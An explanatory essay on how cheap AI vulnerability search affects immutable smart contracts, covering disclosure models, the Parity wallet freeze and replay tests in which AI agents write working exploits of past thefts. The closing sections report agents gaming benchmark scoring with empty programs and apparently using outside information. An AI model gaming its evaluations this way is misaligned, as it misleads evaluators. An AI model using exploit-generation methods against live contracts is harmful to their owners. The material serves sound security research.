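# AI vulnerability discovery in systems whose deployed code cannot be patched

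## Code that cannot be changed and payments that cannot be reversed

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that lets someone use the program in a way its owners never intended. Ordinarily, someone reports the error, the developers write a correction, called a patch, and users install it. Some programs cannot be patched because nobody can alter them once they are running. The best documented of these run on blockchains, where they hold other people's money and a thief who finds an error first can usually keep the proceeds. AI systems are now good at finding errors in code. Whether this protects or exposes the people who rely on unpatchable programs depends partly on how blockchains work.

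### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. No company owns a master copy. The nodes run software with a common procedure for deciding which new entries to accept. Once they have accepted an entry, nobody can erase or modify it (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). Bitcoin's ledger mostly records payments. Ethereum's ledger also stores programs, and its currency is called ether.

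Those programs are smart contracts, which hold and move assets by their own rules. Despite the name, a smart contract need not involve a legal agreement, and it works more like a vending machine. The contract has an address and a balance, anyone may send it a request, and it pays out if the request meets the conditions in its code.

In decentralized finance, or DeFi, smart contracts rather than companies provide trading, lending and similar services. A DeFi lender might take a deposit as security, issue the loan and sell the security if its price falls too far, without an employee reviewing the case. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts for the AI company Anthropic, compare these services to PayPal's but note that DeFi's code and transactions are public. Anyone looking for a flaw can read the program and see how much money it holds.

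### How a payment becomes final

When a user wants to withdraw ether from a lending contract, their wallet software writes a transaction and signs it with a private key, a secret number that is the only proof of ownership. The user also offers a tip for prompt handling. A node checks the signature and the balance, then adds the transaction to its public list of pending transactions, called the mempool, and passes it on to other nodes.

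Anyone who runs a node can watch the mempool, so strangers can see the withdrawal before it happens. Some of them practice front-running, which means getting their own transaction recorded ahead of a pending one to profit from it. A user who wants to keep a transaction out of public view can send it privately to a specialized firm that assembles blocks, the batches of transactions added to the ledger.

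*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide for Ethereum developers, describes how Ethereum adds blocks on a fixed schedule. For each 12-second slot, the network randomly picks one validator, an operator who has deposited 32 ether as security, to propose the next block. Other validators rerun the transactions to check the result, then vote. There is a checkpoint every 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. When validators with two-thirds of all deposited ether have voted to link two successive checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final. A transaction therefore enters the record within seconds if all goes well, and becomes final after about 15 minutes.

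Reversing a final block is possible, but it would cost an attacker at least a third of all the ether that validators have deposited. Two rival versions of history would each need votes from validators holding two-thirds of the deposits, so validators holding at least one-third (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3) would have to vote for both and forfeit their deposits.

A bank keeps its own ledger, so its staff can cancel a mistaken transfer or freeze an account, and a court can order them to. No one has that control over a blockchain. If a flawed contract pays a thief, the nodes accept the payment like any other because it followed the contract's rules.

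Although cryptocurrency payments generally cannot be reversed, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can refuse a customer. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze or confiscate tokens at a given address. Marino and Juels doubt that these controls stop a determined launderer, and the Ethereum guide *Smart contract security* describes stolen assets as "mostly irrecoverable".

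### Unpatchable code and irreversible loss

Writers on cryptocurrency tend to use "immutability" to mean both that nobody can correct code after it is deployed and that nobody can take back a payment. The two properties often occur together on a blockchain, but either can occur alone.

Marino and Juels report two losses in which the faulty software was an AI agent, a program that acts on its own toward a goal. An agent named Lobstar Wilde mistakenly tipped someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of $100 worth. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending ether worth $100,000. An agent's owners can usually rewrite it within hours, but they can't recover the money unless the recipient chooses to return it.

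A theft can sometimes be undone even when the code cannot be changed. Suppose a thief exploits a flaw in an unchangeable contract to drain the stablecoins it holds. If the issuer freezes the tokens before the thief can sell them and compensates the owners, the owners lose nothing in the end, although the contract still has the flaw. Something similar happened without an issuer in October 2025, when Xiao and colleagues' AI agents found a flaw in a live token contract whose developers did not answer messages. An anonymous volunteer took out all the assets at risk and returned them to their owners.

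If the code can be changed but payments cannot be reversed, a finder can prevent a loss by alerting the developers before a thief acts. If payments can be reversed but the code cannot be changed, an issuer or a court may still remedy the loss afterwards. Neither option is available for a contract whose code cannot be changed and whose payments cannot be reversed.

### Degrees of changeability

Some Ethereum applications can be upgraded, even though nobody can change a program after its deployment at an address. The guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that developers can instead change which program runs when a user sends a request. The popular method splits the application into two contracts. The first, called the proxy, stores the balances and the address of the second, which contains the working rules. Users deal only with the proxy, which runs the second contract's code on the proxy's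 data. To upgrade, the developers deploy a new second contract and replace the stored address. The balances stay in the proxy, and most users don't notice the change.

An immutable contract has no replaceable part of this kind. A US appeals court had to define the term in November 2024, in a case about Tornado Cash, a service that pools and shuffles cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. According to Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024), the judges observed that the managers of a changeable contract may make it immutable, but "once a smart contract becomes immutable, no one can reclaim control over it". The court held that immutable contracts are not "property" under the sanctions law the US Treasury had relied on, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions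 on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

Some contracts can be paused even though their rules cannot be replaced. Their developers include a switch that only a trusted party can use to block some or all functions. Consensys Diligence's *Circuit Breakers* describes one design in which the pause suspends most actions and allows only withdrawals. The flaw remains, but owners have a chance to withdraw their assets.

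Even a power this limited needs maintenance. Lido, a service that pools users' ether for validators, had an emergency pause that could be used only once and had to be redeployed every year, according to the research firm Four Pillars. This became more work as Lido came to protect more than ten contracts, and its developers designed a replacement with a permanent address. The replacement also requires the committee in charge to show regularly that it is still active.

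Upgradeable contracts differ mainly in how fast an upgrade takes effect. Some have a timelock, an enforced delay between announcing a change and executing it, which gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, and because a pending repair is visible on a public ledger, it may help attackers find the flaw before it is fixed.

Without a timelock, whoever holds the admin key, the secret that controls the contract, can replace the code as soon as they authorize the change. OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* notes that the holder may be a single person, a group whose members must sign together, or an organization that votes. Authorization takes longer when it requires several signatures or a vote.

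The network itself sits above all of these. If node operators agree to run new software that alters the record, they can restore a deleted program or move stolen funds. This is called a hard fork, and it works cleanly only if nearly everyone agrees, because those who refuse continue the old ledger as a separate network. Ethereum's community carried out a hard fork in 2016 after a theft from a project called The DAO, and the dissenters' version still runs as Ethereum Classic.

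The rule that deployed code stays fixed is a convention among the people who run the software, and it can also be changed this way. *EIP-8298* (Guo, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a new instruction that would let an account take on the code of another deployed contract.

### Why developers give up the power to repair

An administrator who can fix a contract can usually also steal the funds it holds, because the mechanism that lets them correct a rounding error also lets them send every balance to themselves. Users of an upgradeable contract must therefore trust the key holder to be honest and to keep the key from thieves, while users of an immutable contract need only trust the code, which they or someone they trust can read.

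For many Ethereum developers, this permanence is the purpose of the system. Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles* recounts that in November 2025 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, with Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner, published a manifesto urging developers to build systems that rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people. The Defiant's *How 'Trustless' Is Crypto, Really?* quotes one of its complaints: "Upgrade keys still exist."

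There is some evidence that the ability to upgrade a contract can itself create risk. In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 83,085 upgraded contracts and studied 37 real security incidents, which they sorted into eight types of upgrade risk. Four of the types had no countermeasures and had drawn little public attention. A preliminary scan found 31,407 related issues. Most of these would presumably not lead to theft, and 37 incidents is few relative to 83,085 contracts.

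When deployed code cannot be changed, every mistake in it is permanent. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, tells developers in *The Smart Contract Security Mindset* to expect errors in any non-trivial contract, and compares the work to programming hardware, where failure is expensive and change is difficult. Developers can test more and pay outside auditors to read the code before deployment, but neither catches every error.

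The remaining case is the zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people responsible for the software. The finder may be a thief or a white hat, someone who finds or uses a flaw to protect the owners of the assets. To attract white hats, many projects offer a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately. *Smart contract security* gives the example of Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, where a white hat found an error that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. He told the team and collected a large reward.

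Privately reporting a flaw in an immutable contract cannot lead to a fix, so the alternative is to move the assets out. Developers can deploy a sound replacement, copy the balances across and update every other program that refers to the old address. They must then persuade users to switch. Each step takes time and incurs transaction fees. If only depositors can withdraw their funds, each of them must learn of the problem and act on it, ideally before an attacker does.

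### The Parity wallet library

Exit also requires that the door still opens. In November 2017 it closed on 587 wallets at once, and nobody stole anything.

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered multi-signature wallets, which are contracts that release money only when several owners sign. The wallets were popular with start-ups. Each customer's wallet was a small contract that held the ether and relied on a single shared contract, the library, for its working code. The library's address was fixed in every wallet. Parity had released this version on 20 July 2017, after thieves took about $30 million from an earlier one.

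The new library also had an error. Parity had left a set-up step undone, so any stranger could become the library's owner, and an owner could delete it. In August, a user on GitHub, where Parity published its code, pointed this out and recommended completing the step. According to Parity's account of the incident, which Vice reported, the company interpreted the advice as a "convenience enhancement" and put it off to a later update.

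On 6 November a user named devops199 claimed ownership of the library and then destroyed it, which stopped every wallet that depended on it from working. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote on GitHub, under the heading *anyone can kill your contract*. People still disagree about whether it was an accident. The blocked wallets held 513,774.16 ether, according to a Parity count quoted by the security company Sophos. Dollar estimates range from Parity's figure of about $150 million that month to more than $320 million the following April, because the price of ether changed. Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder Gavin Wood, had $98 million in the frozen wallets, according to O'Leary (2017).

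OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* argues that an upgrade mechanism could have switched the wallets to a safe library. That seems right, though OpenZeppelin was promoting its own upgrade system at the time, and such a mechanism would have given somebody control over other people's savings. According to Parity's account, a simpler remedy was for the company to carry out the missing step manually on the library already in use, which would have closed the hole without changing any code. Flaws in unpatchable code can therefore sometimes be fixed if the right person acts on a warning in time, but this warning was public for three months without being acted on.

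After the deletion, Fortune (2017) quoted the cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry as saying that only a hard fork, a change to the network's rules, could bring the contract back. In April 2018 the Parity developer Afri Schoedon proposed one, EIP-999, which would have put a corrected library at the old address without moving or creating any ether. The developer Nick Johnson supported it in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, arguing that recovery is reasonable when it costs little relative to the sum, the owner is unambiguous and the funds are definitively locked.

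Opponents in the forum thread *EIP-999* objected mainly to the precedent. They argued that if a committee could restore one contract, anyone with a large loss would have a reason to lobby or bribe it, while the many people with small losses would get nothing. Some added that a rescue would reward Parity for deploying code without a formal outside audit. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, had tried to answer the charge of favoritism with a standard procedure for all such requests, but critics objected that recoveries should be rare exceptions. Schoedon remarked that both approaches drew objections.

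An informal online vote on EIP-999 went 330 against and 300 in favor, with 9 neutral, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999*. Critics disputed whether the vote measured anything. Parity promised not to split the network, and the proposal failed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was still arguing for a fix that year.

Some owners are still trying to recover their funds. *EIP-XXXX*, a draft posted on behalf of affected parties after November 2025, puts the amount still frozen at over 500,000 ether and proposes a general rule for restoring shared libraries that an outsider has destroyed. One reader suggested avoiding the politics by generating new contract addresses until one matches the deleted library's, then putting the old code there. There are 2^160 possible addresses, about 1.5 × 10^48. A million processors each trying a billion addresses a second would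 need on the order of 10^25 years.

A later change to Ethereum's rules stops anyone from deleting an established contract in this way, so the same accident should not happen there again. But someone could easily find another error in code that cannot be changed, with nobody both willing and able to act on it.

Searching for flaws with AI has become cheap. In their October 2025 search of live contracts, Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 to have an AI agent examine one contract. They point out that the agents that find flaws can also write patches. This helps with most software, but a patch cannot be applied to an immutable contract. It is therefore unclear who benefits when AI makes flaws in these contracts cheaper to find.

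## Theory: who gains when a flaw can be found but not fixed

Long before AI could find software flaws, security researchers debated whether looking for them was worthwhile. They were writing about ordinary software, and almost all of their arguments depend on flaws being patched. When a patch is impossible, some of their conclusions become stronger and others reverse.

### Whether looking for flaws helps defenders

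The usual argument for searching for flaws is that a flaw does less harm if a well-meaning researcher finds it before a criminal does, and that finding and fixing each flaw leaves one fewer in the system. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005), Rescorla accepted the first point but doubted the second.

Announcing a flaw does some harm even when a patch comes with the announcement, because attackers read it and many users install patches months late. Staying silent does no harm unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla therefore needed the probability of rediscovery, r, which is the chance that a second party independently finds the same flaw. Write P for the cost of attacks that follow a public announcement, and Q for the cost of attacks by criminals who find the flaw first and use it quietly. Announcing the flaw lowers expected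 losses only if

r × (Q + P) > P

If r is small, it is better to stay silent about a flaw. To estimate r, Rescorla asked whether the supply of flaws runs down, since finders will often hit the same flaw if the supply is small but hardly ever if it is practically endless. He used 1,391 flaws from a US government database to check whether the rate of discovery fell as programs aged. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined closely. On the reading most favorable to searching, half of a program's flaws came to light in about 2.5 years, but he acknowledged that the supply might not be shrinking at all.

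Rescorla assumed that the patch is released with the announcement. This limits P, because attacks decline as users install the patch and fewer machines remain vulnerable. Users of an immutable contract have no patch to install. If a thief would take the full sum V that the contract holds, the loss is V whether the thief found the flaw alone or read about it. The condition then becomes r × V > V, which no probability r can satisfy. Announcing such a flaw makes sense only if it helps the owners withdraw their money before a thief takes it.

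Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), thought the database too rough for this purpose because it often left out older affected versions, making flaws look younger than they were. They went through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and dated 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied, from May 1998. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. Half of the original flaws found took at least 2.6 years to find, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about two-thirds of all the original flaws had been found by the end of the period.

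Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became less vulnerable with age, and that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

There is decent evidence that searching for flaws makes a program safer over time, at least when its developers try hard, but the improvement comes from repair. Each time someone reported a flaw in OpenBSD, the developers removed it, leaving one fewer for the next attacker to find. If the same people had searched an immutable contract for seven years, they would have found more flaws, but the contract would have stayed as dangerous as before because no one could remove them.

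### Sparse flaws, dense flaws and flaws found twice

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) framed the disagreement as whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one makes a real difference if they are sparse, but if they are dense, attackers just move on to the next. Dan Geer, the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund tied to US intelligence agencies, wanted the US government to outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and then publish them all. He recognized that this would empty rival stockpiles if flaws were sparse but only drive up prices if they were dense.

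Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offered a compromise. Researchers can clean up a particular program, such as the Chrome browser, by studying it hard enough, but there is an enormous amount of other code and developers keep writing more. Nobody can add a flaw to an immutable contract's code after deployment, so it has only the flaws it started with, and a short, careful program may have none. Any upgrade to an upgradeable contract can introduce a new flaw. (An immutable contract can still become unsafe if it relies on another contract that changes, as the Parity wallets did.) Even so, sparse flaws help the owners of an immutable contract only if somebody finds them before deployment or the owners can exit. Schneier, in his question, and Geer, in his plan, both assume that a known flaw will be fixed.

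Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), from the research institute RAND, examined about 200 flaws that private parties had found and kept secret, and checked how many later became public. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. CyberScoop reported that others had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

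In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, phones and an encryption library. They found that 12.7% of the flaws had been reported independently by at least two parties, with rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Their July version gave higher figures for the two browsers, but they corrected it in October after finding that Google's own testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates. Ozment (2005), replying to Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had earlier found a rate of just under 8% for Microsoft's security bulletins.

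The cryptographer Matt Blaze compared the two 2017 studies, using the higher July figures, and called the data "unsatisfying and somewhat contradictory". Differences between the samples probably explain some of the conflict. Companies pay many people to search the same popular browsers, while the owners of a secret flaw try to choose one that others will miss. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also pointed out that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, whereas people who object to governments keeping flaws secret mostly want to know how often adversaries find the same flaws and keep them secret too.

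Patches also affect measurements of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscovery in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Patching would partly explain this, since nobody can rediscover a flaw after developers fix it. A flaw in an immutable contract stays in place, so people can rediscover it for as long as the network runs. RAND's 14-year figure is therefore more relevant, though it describes people searching by hand.

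### What happens when both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the question that AI raises most directly: what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at searching. The offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war, is how easily attackers succeed compared with defenders, given each side's resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe let this balance change with how much both sides invest, whereas most scholars had treated it as a fixed property of an era's technology.

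Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D. The number of flaws that attackers can expect to have to themselves is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The average number of flaws attackers can use is the number they find multiplied by the share defenders miss. In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, they have 2.5. If each finds nine, they have 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, they have none. More searching helps attackers until both sides have found half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They use automated discovery as a case study and conclude that its short-term effect is ambiguous, but that in the long run it favors defenders if they can find flaws faster than developers introduce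 new ones.

The formula treats a flaw that both sides have found as worthless to the attacker. That is reasonable if defenders patch what they find, and the two researchers' summary in War on the Rocks refers to flaws that the defender has failed to "discover and patch". For an immutable contract with no exit, the fraction has to be replaced by 1, because a thief can use a flaw whether or not defenders know about it. The formula then becomes E[S] = min(N, A). As attackers put in more effort, the expected number of flaws they can exploit rises until they have found them all and never falls, so the curve no longer has the half that favors defenders.

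Even with patches, the formula may understate the risk to smart contracts, because it counts flaws and a thief often needs only one. When each side finds nine flaws out of ten, the average of 0.9 means that the attackers have a 90% chance of finding the one flaw the defenders missed.

The model also cannot represent a patch that arrives late, because each side invests in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but said they had not explored this in depth.

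### A race to find one flaw

Modeling discovery as a race between attackers and defenders brings time back into the analysis. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a contract has one serious flaw. Attackers find it at a rate of a = 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5% chance in any year, which is not far from RAND's annual figure. Defenders find it at a rate of d = 0.10 a year. The two searches are independent, and attackers steal the money as soon as they find the flaw.

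If defenders can patch instantly, whoever finds the flaw first wins, and the long-run chance of a loss is a/(a + d) = 0.05/0.15, or one third. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, one side finds the flaw sooner, but the chance of a loss is still 0.5/1.5, or one third.

With a patch that takes three months, attackers get a second opportunity: they can find the flaw after the defenders have found it and before the patch is out. The long-run chance of loss is then

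a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) × (1 − exp(−0.25a))

which is about 34% at the original speed and 41% at the higher one. The delay matters more when attackers are fast because they can do more with three months. Three months is not an unusual wait. RAND researchers put the average gap between minor software updates at 20 days for mobile phones and 178 days for industrial control systems.

If there is no patch and no exit, d has no effect. The chance of a loss within ten years is 1 − exp(−10a), which is 39% at the attackers' original speed. At ten times that speed it is over 99%, even if defenders also become a thousand times faster.

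Exit falls between an instant patch and no response. Let q be the probability that a defender's discovery leads promptly to a successful exit, with the flaw staying open if the exit fails. The chance of loss is then q times the chance with an instant patch, plus (1 − q) times the chance with no patch and no exit. A 50% chance of a successful exit therefore closes half of the gap in risk between an immutable contract and an instantly patched one. The same arithmetic works if q is the share of the money that gets out.

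| Chance of loss | Long run, original speed | Long run, ten times faster | Ten years, original speed | Ten years, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant patch | 33% | 33% | 26% | 33% |
| Patch after three months | 34% | 41% | 27% | 41% |
| No patch, exit works 90% of the time | 40% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| No patch, exit works 50% of the time | 67% | 67% | 33% | 66% |
| No patch, no exit | 100% | 100% | 39% | over 99% |

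The long-run columns show that somebody eventually robs every flawed contract that nobody can patch or leave. Slow searching only delays the theft, but that delay may have been most of the protection owners had. Exits have to work very well to make up for losing it. After the speed-up, q would need to be about 91% just to bring the ten-year risk back to the 39% that owners faced before, when they had no exit.

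### When both sides use the same AI

The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is doubtful if both can rent the same model. Thor Lancelot Simon questioned it for human searchers on a mailing list in June 2004, saying that in his experience other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the extent of this was "certainly an open question". Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, may be an example. Herr and colleagues recount that it went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, and that this would favor defenders.

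When attackers and defenders find a flaw at the same time, the effect on the chance of loss depends on who acts faster. Suppose half of the attackers' discoveries at the original speed now coincide with the defenders', perhaps because both sides run a new model on the day it comes out. Attackers find the flaw alone at a rate of 0.025 a year, defenders find it alone at 0.075, and both find it together at 0.025. If the defenders win ties, the long-run chance of loss falls from 33% to 20%. If the attackers win ties, because a theft takes minutes and a patch takes weeks, it rises from 33% to 40%. For an immutable contract with no exit, the overlap makes no difference, since the attackers' total rate is still 0.05.

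Defenders may also fail to get the full benefit of a faster search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but that developers had so far fully patched fewer than 1% of what it had found, because people had to check the reports first. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in similar work on the Linux operating system, with hundreds of potential bugs waiting for somebody to sort through them. If a backlog like this stretched the patch delay in the race from three months to a year, the long-run chance of loss at the higher search speed would be 60% instead of 41%. Faster discovery can therefore hurt the owners of patchable software as well, at least for a while, although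 they can work through the backlog and owners of unpatchable systems cannot.

The fixed rates are the least realistic part of the model. Writing about the RAND results in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, Geer and Callas (2017) noted that the subject is "sentient opponents, not stray alpha particles or metal fatigue". Attackers look where the money is, so a contract with a large balance will have a higher *a* than one with a small balance. A thief also keeps the whole balance, while a white hat receives only a fraction of it, so attackers can afford some searches that defenders cannot. Assuming the same tenfold speed-up for both sides is therefore a simplification that may favor defenders.

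### New code and old code

The defenders' best opportunity comes before the race starts at deployment. Until a contract goes live, it holds no money and its developers can still rewrite any line. If an AI search finds a flaw at that point, they can patch it in the ordinary way.

Let s be the chance that this early search finds the flaw. With no patch or exit afterwards, the ten-year chance of loss becomes (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−10a)). Even at the higher speed, a search that catches nine flaws in ten cuts the risk from over 99% to about 10%. The true risk might be lower still, because attackers with the same AI would tend to miss the same flaws. This overlap favors defenders because they search first. The search is also cheap, if the $1.22 per contract that Xiao and colleagues paid is any guide.

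Carlini and colleagues base their long-run optimism on this kind of advantage. They expect that attackers may gain in the short term but that defenders will eventually use AI models to fix bugs "before new code ever ships". That seems plausible for code that has yet to ship. For an immutable contract deployed in 2020, s is permanently zero. A search that could have led to a fix before deployment can now produce only a warning, which is useful only to the extent that it helps people exit the contract.

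Smart contracts therefore divide into those whose authors could check them with capable AI before deployment and those whose authors could not. The division depends on when the code was deployed rather than when it was written, because a developer who copies an old contract can still search the copy for flaws before deploying it, although the original remains unchanged.

New code does not keep this advantage indefinitely. Developers of patchable software can search it again with each better model and fix the flaws they find. Developers of an immutable contract must find its flaws before deployment, with the AI available at the time, while attackers can keep searching with every later model. A contract checked carefully in 2026 may be as exposed as old code by 2028.

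The best reply to this is that the number of flaws is finite. The OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter started from had about 10 million lines, and a typical contract is tiny by comparison, so a thorough search might find every flaw and leave later models nothing to discover. This is the half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favors defenders, applied before deployment. It is probably the strongest argument that AI will make immutable contracts safer in the long run, but when a search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the last flaw is gone or the model wasn't good enough to see it.

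### Years of survival as evidence

If a contract has held a lot of money for years without a theft, that is evidence that it is safer than one deployed last week. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how well people were searching for flaws.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a contract has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw when it goes live, and that attackers would find the flaw at 0.05 a year. If it survives five years, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is flawed at

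0.5 × exp(−0.25) / (0.5 × exp(−0.25) + 0.5)

or about 44%. Five quiet years have moved the estimate by only six points, because attackers at that rate would usually have missed the flaw anyway. Had they been searching at 0.5 a year throughout, the same five years would have brought it down to about 8%.

If the search rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 at the end of the fifth year, the chance that the contract is flawed is still 44%, because its history hasn't changed. But the chance of a theft in the coming year rises from about 2% to 17%. The owners' confidence is based on the contract surviving weaker attackers than the ones it now faces. If it continues to survive, one quiet year at the higher rate provides as much evidence that it is sound as ten at the lower rate.

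This calculation assumes that AI finds the same flaws that people did, only faster. If it also finds kinds of flaw that people almost never noticed, the old record is practically no guide to those. The RAND figures suggest that some flaws are much harder to find than others. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would compound to about 56% over 14 years, but the reported figure was 40%. The flaws left after people have searched for a long time will tend to be the ones people find difficult, and a new method may not find them difficult.

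OpenBSD is a later example. In 2005, Ozment and Schechter's model implied that roughly 40 of the system's original flaws were still undiscovered, and developers and outside researchers kept looking for another two decades. Carlini and colleagues then ran Mythos Preview on the code about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The developers patched the old flaw, which would have been impossible in an immutable contract.

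Survival is also an unreliable sign of security for reasons unrelated to AI. Ozment and Schechter warned that the number of flaws people report depends on their effort and skill, which the records do not show. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of fixes in the Mozilla project rose and fell with the number of people making them. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, described a "honeymoon effect", a quiet period after a program's release before anyone has found its flaws. A contract may have gone years without a theft because it is sound, or because it never held enough money to justify a week of a skilled person's time. Cheap AI searches first remove the protection that comes from holding too little to be worth attacking. Thieves have already robbed contracts that had run for years without trouble.

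## Laboratory tests of AI agents on past thefts

Because a blockchain keeps its whole history, researchers can recreate past thefts. They copy the ledger as it stood just before the theft, give an AI agent access to the same contract, and see whether it gets the money too. Since 2025, several teams have done this with hundreds of thefts. The share of contracts the agents robbed ranged from none in one test to all in another, partly because AI models improved and partly because the tests differed.

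### How a replay test works

A replay test uses a contract that someone has robbed in the past. Researchers make a private copy of the blockchain as it stood shortly before the theft, with the same balances, prices and code. The agent gets the contract's address, some simulated money and a way to send transactions to the copy, but not to the real network. It reads the code, writes an exploit (a working attack, not just a description of a flaw) and runs it. If the exploit fails, the agent studies what went wrong and tries again until it succeeds or time runs out.

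A program then compares the agent's balance before and after. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the agent started with a million units of the network's currency, had an hour to work, and passed if it finished at least 0.1 units richer. The threshold excludes the tiny gains anyone can make by trading between exchanges whose prices differ slightly.

Testing an attack on a copied blockchain gives a clearer measure of success than most tests in computer security. The same starting state and the same transactions always produce the same result, so an attack that makes money on the copy would have made money on the real network if nobody had interfered. Someone who checks an AI-written bug report, by contrast, has to decide whether the bug is real, whether an attacker could reach it and how much harm it would do. The blockchain result is also in dollars. Xiao and colleagues point out that to price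 a flaw in ordinary software, researchers have to guess at the number of users, the damage and the cost of repair.

Even so, a profit can mislead if the agent can get information from outside the copy. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested an off-the-shelf coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 20 Ethereum thefts in which the attacker had manipulated a price. Any profit over $100 counted as a success. The agent succeeded in 10 cases at first, according to *When AI agent finds bug but cant break* (2026). After Park and Gleason isolated the copy properly, it succeeded in 2. Presumably the agent had earlier used outside information that no real attacker would have had at the time.

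Agents also exploit the scoring. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) at first gave partial credit for attack code that merely compiled, and some agents earned it by submitting empty programs. It now gives no credit unless the attack takes money.

### How much the agents could take

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a general-purpose AI model software for reading contracts and testing attacks on a copy. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 thefts from April 2021 to April 2025, 432 runs in total, with up to five test attacks per run. At least one run succeeded for 26 of the 36 thefts.

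The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 39 of its 72 runs, while the three cheapest succeeded in 11 to 13 each. The six models together succeeded in 124 runs, or 29%. The paper also gives an overall success rate of 16.8%, which does not match its table and may be a rate per attempt. Testing and retrying made a large difference. o3-pro's first attack worked in 14% of its runs, but by the fifth attempt it had succeeded in 54%.

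In the study's most quoted result, A1 succeeded on 17 of the 27 thefts (63%) in a collection called VERITE. ItyFuzz, an older tool that searches for flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs, had solved 10 of them. VERITE is also the name of a tool of that kind, and the collection contains only thefts that tool had already reproduced, so automated search could solve all 27. Four of A1's successes earned practically nothing, but Gervais and Zhou counted them after checking by hand that the attacks used the real flaw. If success means taking a noticeable amount of money, A1 succeeded on 13 of the 27, or 48%.

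A1's attacks took $9.33 million in total, of which $8.59 million came from the 2021 attack on a project called Uranium. The other 25 successful attacks took about $740,000 combined. The real thieves often took far more, including $40.8 million from Uranium and $8.6 million from SafeMoon, where A1 took about $10,000. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find working attacks rather than to maximize the takings, so its totals understate what an agent designed to take more could steal.

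In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues tested models on a much larger collection, SCONE-bench, which has 405 contracts that thieves stole from between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight tries each, exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

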